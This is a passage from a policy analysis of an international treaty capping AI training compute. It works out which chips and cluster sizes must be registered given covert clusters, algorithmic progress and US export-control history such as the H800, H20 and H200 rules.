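A developer can also make a model more capable without adding training compute by letting it work longer on each question. MIRI's estimate leaves this out because the cost per task is usually small. One study found that a language model could produce a working cyberattack for about $24. The critic replied that the cost of running models does matter for tasks at the limit of their abilities.

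If a trained model can do a dangerous task in a few hours on a few chips, no coverage threshold will prevent it, and the only protection is to keep anyone from training the model. If the task takes thousands of chips for months, the parties could apply the formula for p* to running models too, with a separate cap. Scher and Thiergart expect that future agreements may need to cover post-training and running models as well as pre-training. A threshold for running models would probably have to be lower than one for training, since the chips can work on separate questions and slow links between them would barely reduce their output.

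### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues aim to stop algorithmic progress. Their draft prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, and limits monitored training runs to methods on an approved list. They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track using interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

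Lowering g would do more for the chip threshold than improving any other input. After five years at g = 3, p* would be 1/243 of its starting value, compared with 1/7.6 at g = 1.5. But Rahman assumes the rate of 1.5, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future research how much a research ban would slow the decline.

Some evidence suggests that the compute limits themselves would slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest gains appear only at scale, researchers without large clusters can neither benefit from them nor easily discover them. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that many changes look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* traced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that about half would have been possible on hardware no faster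 than eight H100s. A group could do that work with half of the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft leaves unmonitored.

Better data may be even harder to restrict than better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent progress comes from better data, obtained by filtering web text, generating synthetic examples and buying material from specialist companies. The draft lists data curation and generation among the methods it covers. But people clean and organize text for many reasons, and an inspector could hardly tell from the work alone whether it was for a prohibited model.

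#### When AI does the research

Restrictions on researchers are designed for human researchers. MIRI thinks AI systems could plausibly do advanced AI research on their own within a couple of years, and cites OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028. If many people had such systems, interviews and employment records would reveal much less about who was doing the research. Scher and colleagues want the treaty in force before that happens, because afterwards it would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

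How far this would raise g is disputed. Economists measure the returns to research with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers makes the next one come faster. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of 1. It adds that many of them are based on 3-fold progress a year and would be higher with its own figure of 10-fold. They would be lower if software gains require larger training runs, a possibility they don't account for. On balance, Epoch AI's author considers a runaway acceleration less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out.

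A training cap is most useful if that compute bottleneck is real, because the bottleneck would slow automated researchers as well as human ones. If it isn't real, automated researchers could make even the g of 16 in the first table too low.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The parties could also accept some progress and lower the cap to match. As argued in an earlier section, a drafter can tolerate an error of about a factor of two in p*. To stay within that margin, the parties would have to revise the cap every 20 months at g = 1.5, every seven or eight months at g = 3, and every three months at g = 16. If they reviewed it every two years, the cap would be nine times too high just before each review at g = 3, and 36 times too high at g = 6.

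Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can change thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto. So if the cap needs to fall every few months, both governments would have to agree each time. A treaty could instead write the decline into its text and require agreement to stop it, which would probably be harder to negotiate but easier to maintain.

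Lowering the treaty's threshold is still much easier than finding chips that people have already bought. A chip sold today may work for five years or more. Over five years, a threshold of 793 TFLOP/s falls to 3.3 TFLOP/s at g = 3, and to about 100 at g = 1.5. If the registry covers only chips above the current p*, each revision will bring in older chips whose location nobody recorded. It would be easier to have makers record the first buyer of every chip above the threshold expected in five years, and to start inspecting a chip only when the threshold falls to its level. This would add a modest burden for data-centre chips, but for consumer hardware it would amount to a sales register of ordinary computers, which may be reason enough not to promise to hold capability fixed for that long.

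The cluster threshold also has to fall. Scher and colleagues note that the size of cluster to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year if algorithmic progress followed its historical trend. Their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 5.3 after one year and 1.8 after two, and after about two and a half years a single H100 would reach it. For the fastest chips, the cluster threshold would then be no different from a chip threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other parts of verification do.

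### Starting with a margin

A lower starting cap gives the parties more time before they have to revise anything. A cap set at 1/m of the level they consider dangerous lasts for ln m / ln g years. A hundredfold margin would last 11 years at g = 1.5, 4.2 at g = 3, 2.6 at g = 6 and 1.7 at g = 16.

MIRI gives algorithmic progress as one reason for setting the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier. When it explained the figure, it assumed a treaty would take effect roughly one or two years later. Progress over that period would shrink the margin by a factor of 3 to 9 at g = 3, or 10 to 100 at Epoch AI's rate of 10. MIRI also admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, so the size of the margin is unknown. It describes the cap as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

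The draft contains a second margin for secret research. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so anyone could use a prohibited method in them without an inspector seeing it. This exemption is safe only until illegal research produces methods a hundred times better than those on the approved list. That would take about 11 years if the restrictions hold g to 1.5, or about four years if they fail completely and g stays at 3.

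With a margin, the treaty covers weak chips from the first day. Starting at 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁶ FLOP immediately lowers the base-case threshold from 793 to 7.9 TFLOP/s, whereas a cap that started at 10²⁶ and fell threefold a year would take 4.2 years to get there. The higher starting cap delays the effect on consumers and gives researchers time to measure g and η before anyone has to decide about gaming cards and desktops. But manufacturers would ship hundreds of millions of those machines in the meantime, with no record of where they went.

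## How uncertain the threshold is, and which chips it falls among

The formula for p* has the cap in the numerator and the uncertain inputs in the denominator, so a tenfold error in any input except g moves the threshold tenfold. Algorithmic progress, g, compounds, so a tenfold error in it moves the threshold a hundredfold over two years. A drafter is unlikely to be wrong about every input in the same direction, so the overall uncertainty is smaller than the product of the individual ranges.

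### Combining the ranges

Suppose a drafter is 90 percent sure that each input lies within a certain range. The simplest way to combine the ranges is to treat the inputs as independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. The width of a range, in factors of ten, is then

width = log₁₀(highest value / lowest value)

The drafter combines the widths by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The ranges below are illustrative, but they cover most of the evidence on each input.

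| Input | 90% range | Highest / lowest | Width | Width squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cluster size (N) | 1,000 to 1 million chips | 1,000 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 60% |
| Algorithmic progress (g), over two years | 1.5 to 16 a year | 114 | 2.06 | 4.23 | 28% |
| Run duration (T) | 3 months to 2 years | 8 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Distribution efficiency (η) | 0.15 to 1 | 6.7 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 5% |
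| Utilization (U) | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1% |

The squares add up to 14.9, and the square root of that sum is 3.86. Ten to the power 3.86 is about 7,000, so the top of the 90 percent range for p* is about 7,000 times the bottom. Combining every extreme would have given a factor of 15 million.

Research on N would reduce the uncertainty much more than research on U. Narrowing N to a tenfold range would reduce the factor from about 7,200 to about 420, while knowing U exactly would reduce it only to about 6,900. For a treaty that limits only FLOP and doesn't try to hold capability fixed, the calculation can omit g, which reduces the factor to about 1,800.

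The next table gives the resulting thresholds in TFLOP/s. The last column assumes that the parties lower the cap for two years to hold capability fixed.

| Starting cap (FLOP) | Middle estimate at the start | 90% range at the start | 90% range after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 9.5 | 0.22 to 400 | 0.005 to 33 |
| 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 to 4,000 | 0.05 to 330 |
| 10²⁶ | 950 | 22 to 40,000 | 0.5 to 3,300 |
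| 10²⁷ | 9,500 | 220 to 400,000 | 5 to 33,000 |

The middle estimates are close to the base case, though partly by luck. The middle value of N is about 32,000 chips, three times the base case's 10,000, but shorter runs and a lower η offset most of the difference.

There is an even chance that the true threshold is lower than the middle estimate, so a drafter who wants to be 95 percent sure that exempt chips cannot be used to break the cap has to use the bottom of the range. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, that means covering chips from 22 TFLOP/s instead of 950.

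For data-centre chips, the evidence supports narrower ranges of 10,000 to 1 million for N, 0.4 to 0.6 for U, and 0.75 to 1 for η. These narrow the 90 percent range for p* to a factor of about 160 at the start and 1,000 after two years. The middle estimate for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP falls from 950 to 106 TFLOP/s, because the new ranges exclude the small clusters and low efficiencies that had kept it high. With these ranges, g also becomes about as important as N.

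### Whether the inputs vary together

The calculation assumed independence, but a larger hidden cluster probably has to spread over more sites, which lowers its efficiency. When two inputs with widths a and b vary together, their combined width squared is

a² + b² + 2ρab

Here ρ is the correlation between their logarithms, which can range from −1 to 1. If ρ is −0.5 for N and η, the last term is 2 × (−0.5) × 3.00 × 0.82, or about −2.5. The total falls from 14.9 to 12.4, and the range of p* narrows from a factor of 7,200 to a factor of 3,300.

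Two other pairs may also offset each other. Outsiders may find a large cluster sooner than a small one, which would shorten T as N rises. Slower algorithmic progress makes longer runs worthwhile, so T rises as g falls. But weak enforcement would raise N, T and g together. If inspectors have poor access and governments ignore the research ban, a state could hide more chips for longer while algorithms improve faster. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the table uses 0.5 throughout to show the size of the effect.

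| Assumption | Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 7,200 |
| N and η offset each other | 3,300 |
| N and η, N and T, and T and g all offset each other | 630 |
| N, T and g rise together | 115,000 |

Assuming independence is therefore not cautious. A drafter may learn more from a few complete scenarios than from a single distribution. For example, a cap might start at 10²⁶ FLOP and fall for two years to hold capability fixed. With good enforcement, N might be 5,000, T six months, U 0.4, η 1 and g 1.5, which gives a threshold of 1,400 TFLOP/s. With poor enforcement, N might be 300,000, T two years, U and η both 0.5, and g 6, which gives a threshold of 0.6 TFLOP/s.

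The first threshold is above the speed of an H100, and the second is below the speed of an office desktop. Weak enforcement therefore requires a registry of almost every computer, which a weakly enforced treaty could hardly maintain.

### Where real chips fall

The next table compares the base case with actual hardware. Its last column shows how much training compute 10,000 of each chip could provide under the base case's assumptions. A chip needs covering if that figure reaches the cap.

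| Chip | Kind | Speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Hidden run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 7763 | Server processor, 2021 | 5 (32-bit) | 160 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Typical office desktop | Graphics processor | 10 | 160 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ | Server processor, 2023 | 115 | 1,800 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA V100 | Data-centre AI chip, 2017 | 125 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA H20 | Data-centre AI chip for China | 148 | 2,400 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
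| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 165 | 5,300 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Gaming card | 210 | 6,700 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA A100 | Data-centre AI chip, 2020 | 312 | 5,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Data-centre AI chip | 750 | 12,000 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | Data-centre AI chips | 990 | 15,840 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| NVIDIA B200 | Data-centre AI chip | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

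Most of these speeds are the makers' ratings. The H20 figure comes from IFP, an American think tank. The Ascend 910C figure is inferred from IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which puts the H200's processing power about 32 percent above the 910C's. The Xeon figure is 56 cores times 1,024 operations per cycle times 2 billion cycles per second, and real workloads would fall short of it.

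In the base case, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP gives a threshold of 7.9 TFLOP/s, which covers every chip in the table except the older server processor. A cap of 10²⁵ raises the threshold to 79 TFLOP/s, which also exempts the desktops but still covers the gaming cards and the newer server processor. At 10²⁶ the threshold is 793 TFLOP/s and covers only the H100, H200 and B200. At 10²⁷ it is 7,930 TFLOP/s and covers none of the chips.

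The Ascend 910C falls 5 percent below the 10²⁶ threshold. The calculation is far too imprecise to justify exempting China's leading AI chip while covering its American competitors, and no American negotiator would agree to that exemption. A sensible drafter would lower the threshold into the wide gap between the A100 and the Ascend, or even further.

The Xeon is the most awkward entry because many data centres run processors like it for ordinary business software, yet on paper it is nearly as fast as a V100. Its memory can supply only about 0.3 terabytes per second, and it lacks the fast links of an AI chip, so its real U and η may be much lower than the base case assumes. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, measurements would have to confirm this before the Xeon could be exempt.

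TPP can overstate how fast gaming cards train. An RTX 4090 does 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it adds up the results in 32-bit numbers, the usual practice in training, and 330 trillion when it adds them up in 16-bit. TPP uses the higher speed. A threshold of TPP 4,800 therefore covers this card but would exempt a data-centre chip rated at 290 TFLOP/s, even though that chip trains faster. A treaty could avoid this by specifying both the number format and how the chip adds up its results.

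The uncertainty ranges also give a rough probability that each chip needs covering.

| Chip | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁶ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office desktop | 51% | 16% | 2% | under 1% |
| RTX 4090 | 90% | 60% | 22% | 4% |
| A100 | 94% | 70% | 31% | 7% |
| H100 | 98% | 85% | 51% | 16% |
| B200 | 99% | 92% | 65% | 26% |

These probabilities come from the first set of ranges, at the start of the treaty, and assume the same N and η for every chip. They are probably too high for desktops and gaming cards, which have slow links, and too low for the A100, H100 and B200. Even so, they support covering H100s under any of the published caps. Even under the highest cap, leaving H100s out would carry a one-in-six chance of a gap, which is a lot to accept when covering them would mean registering only industrial equipment.

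### What the US export-control lines would protect

Treaty drafters have borrowed thresholds that the United States already uses to distinguish between chips. The best known is a TPP of 4,800, which is 300 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. In the base case, 10,000 chips at that speed could do 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so this threshold would protect a cap at or above that figure. That figure is 38 times the lowest published cap and about 4 percent of the highest.

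No one derived the export-control line from a cap on training compute, so its match with any cap is accidental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states its aim as limiting China's access to advanced computing for weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, also does not restrict sales within either the United States or China, which a treaty's chip line would have to cover.

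#### The link-speed test of 2022

According to DIGITIMES, the 2022 controls had two criteria, processing power and the speed of a chip's links. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a processing power of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of an A100's links. The link-speed criterion exempted fast chips that seemed unsuited to large clusters.

NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that it announced in March 2023 for the Chinese market. It had slower links between chips but kept the H100's 16-bit computing speed. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in less than two months. The formula gives a consistent figure of 47 days, assuming 2,048 chips running at 40 percent of 990 TFLOP/s and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

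A few thousand exempt chips, in a cluster much smaller than the base case assumes, performed more than three times the training compute that the lowest proposed cap would allow. The criterion failed because slow links alone were enough to exempt a chip, even one with 80 GB of memory like the H800.

#### The density tests of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but found that this would catch gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. They added two tests: performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The table shows what these rules required for exports to China.

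| Kind of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| Data centre | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |

The Bureau's reason for the density test is similar to the reasoning behind p*. It wanted to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", which in the formula means using a larger N to make up for a lower p. But the Bureau set no N, T or total, so the rule provides no way to determine whether 1,600 is low enough.

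Density mainly measures how modern a chip is. Newer chips do more work per square millimetre and usually per watt, so the test tends to exempt old and inefficient ones. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, a density of about 2.5, and falls outside all the lines in the table. Yet in a year, 10,000 V100s could do 16 times as much training compute as the lowest cap allows.

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, was also just below both lines, with an exact TPP of 2,368 against the limit of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against 3.2. IFP estimated in 2025 that China already had about a million of them. A million H20s could do 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilization, almost twice the highest published cap. The US government restricted exports of the H20 that year, after most of those sales. A chip line protects a cap only while N stays near the assumed value, and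 ordinary legal trade can raise the number of exempt chips a hundredfold.

The United States also has a cluster limit, which restricts sales of chips for any "supercomputer" in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supercomputer is defined as a system that reaches 200 petaflop/s (2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach this limit. That is roughly 400 H100-equivalents, 25 times the cluster threshold of 16 in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

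IFP also used this limit to look for a violation. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have required four to nine months on a cluster below the limit. IFP thought such a slow run was unlikely and inferred that Tencent probably had a larger cluster. A treaty inspector could do the same calculation for any published model whose size and training time seem inconsistent with the declared hardware.

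The US method of calculating TPP is worth copying. CSET explains that officials calculate it at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. If a maker divides one fast chip into four slow ones on the same board, the board still counts as one fast chip. A treaty that measured each piece of silicon separately could exempt the same product because of how the maker assembled it.

#### The rule for the H200

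In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export policy for chips well above the TPP line of 4,800. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case, rather than presuming refusal, on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

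The rule changed how officials review applications, but these chips still need a licence. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still uses the 2022 control category and TPP. IFP was presumably using the 1,600 threshold when it described the H200 in December 2025 as almost ten times over the thresholds, since the H200 is only 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

A treaty threshold at a TPP of 21,000 would equal 1,310 TFLOP/s and, in the base case, would protect a cap of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the Bureau chose that figure for other reasons. An exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of US shipments. The second condition limits N, but only in proportion to American purchases. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that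 this condition would allow just under a million H200s. At 40 percent utilization, that many could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

### When the threshold reaches ordinary computers

If p* falls among desktops or gaming cards, a drafter can change any of the formula's inputs. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held at their base-case values, to exempt two kinds of hardware under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

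| Change | To exempt a 10 TFLOP/s desktop | To exempt an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap (C) above | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Reduce the hidden cluster (N) below | 7,900 chips | 380 chips |
| Shorten the run (T) below | 290 days | 14 days |
| Show that η is below | 0.79 | 0.038 |

These values leave no margin for error. In theory, the desktop is easy to exempt because it is only slightly above the threshold, but the gaming card is 26 times above it.

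Raising the cap is the only option that requires no new inspections or measurements, but it would let everyone legally train larger models. Exempting an RTX 5090 this way would permit 26 times as much training compute, equivalent to about three years of algorithmic progress at a threefold annual rate. That would be too risky if the parties believe 10²⁴ FLOP is near the level of danger. If they chose that cap mainly to leave a large margin, they could give up part of the margin for a simpler registry.

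The threshold p* is inversely proportional to N, the size of the largest cluster that could stay hidden, so better detection that halves N doubles p*. Better detection could work for hardware close to the threshold, but 380 gaming cards need less than half a megawatt with cooling, far too little for satellites to pick out, and a search of buildings would not reveal desktops.

Rented computing adds another difficulty. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran describe pointed out that if someone can split a job across roughly ten clusters, the monitoring threshold has to be about ten times lower, as the formula also implies. Cloud companies could instead look for coordinated use across accounts, but they would have to log and compare the activity of many lawful customers, which would reduce those customers' privacy.

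More frequent inspections shorten T. Suppose inspectors need to visit twice during a run to have a good chance of catching it. Exempting desktops would then require a visit about every five months, and exempting the RTX 5090 would require one every week. Weekly visits to every hall of gaming cards would probably cost more than registering the cards.

A second criterion, such as memory size or link speed, exempts chips whose η is low enough to keep their total below the cap. It adds little burden for owners, and makers can't easily dispute the measurements. The January 2026 rule already requires independent laboratories to test samples of chips for processing speed, memory bandwidth, memory size and link speed. But, as before, better training software could overturn the estimate of η behind the criterion. Makers can also quickly design a product around a single criterion, as happened with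 the H800.

The treaty could instead keep a low threshold and set lighter requirements for owners of the slower chips. For example, US exporters have to notify the government 25 days before sending an RTX 4090 to China, but don't go through a full licence review. A treaty could require sellers to report only bulk orders of gaming cards. This leaves p* unchanged but makes large collections of cards easier to notice, which lowers N for that class.

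Because the inputs multiply, several moderate changes can replace one extreme change. If the parties raise the cap to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, improve detection enough to halve N, and shorten T to six months, the threshold rises twelvefold, from 7.9 to 95 TFLOP/s. Desktops are then well below it, and an RTX 5090 could remain exempt if its η stayed below 0.45 instead of 0.038. The open test on gaming cards suggested earlier could show whether η stays that low. The six-month limit would still apply only at sites that inspectors know about.
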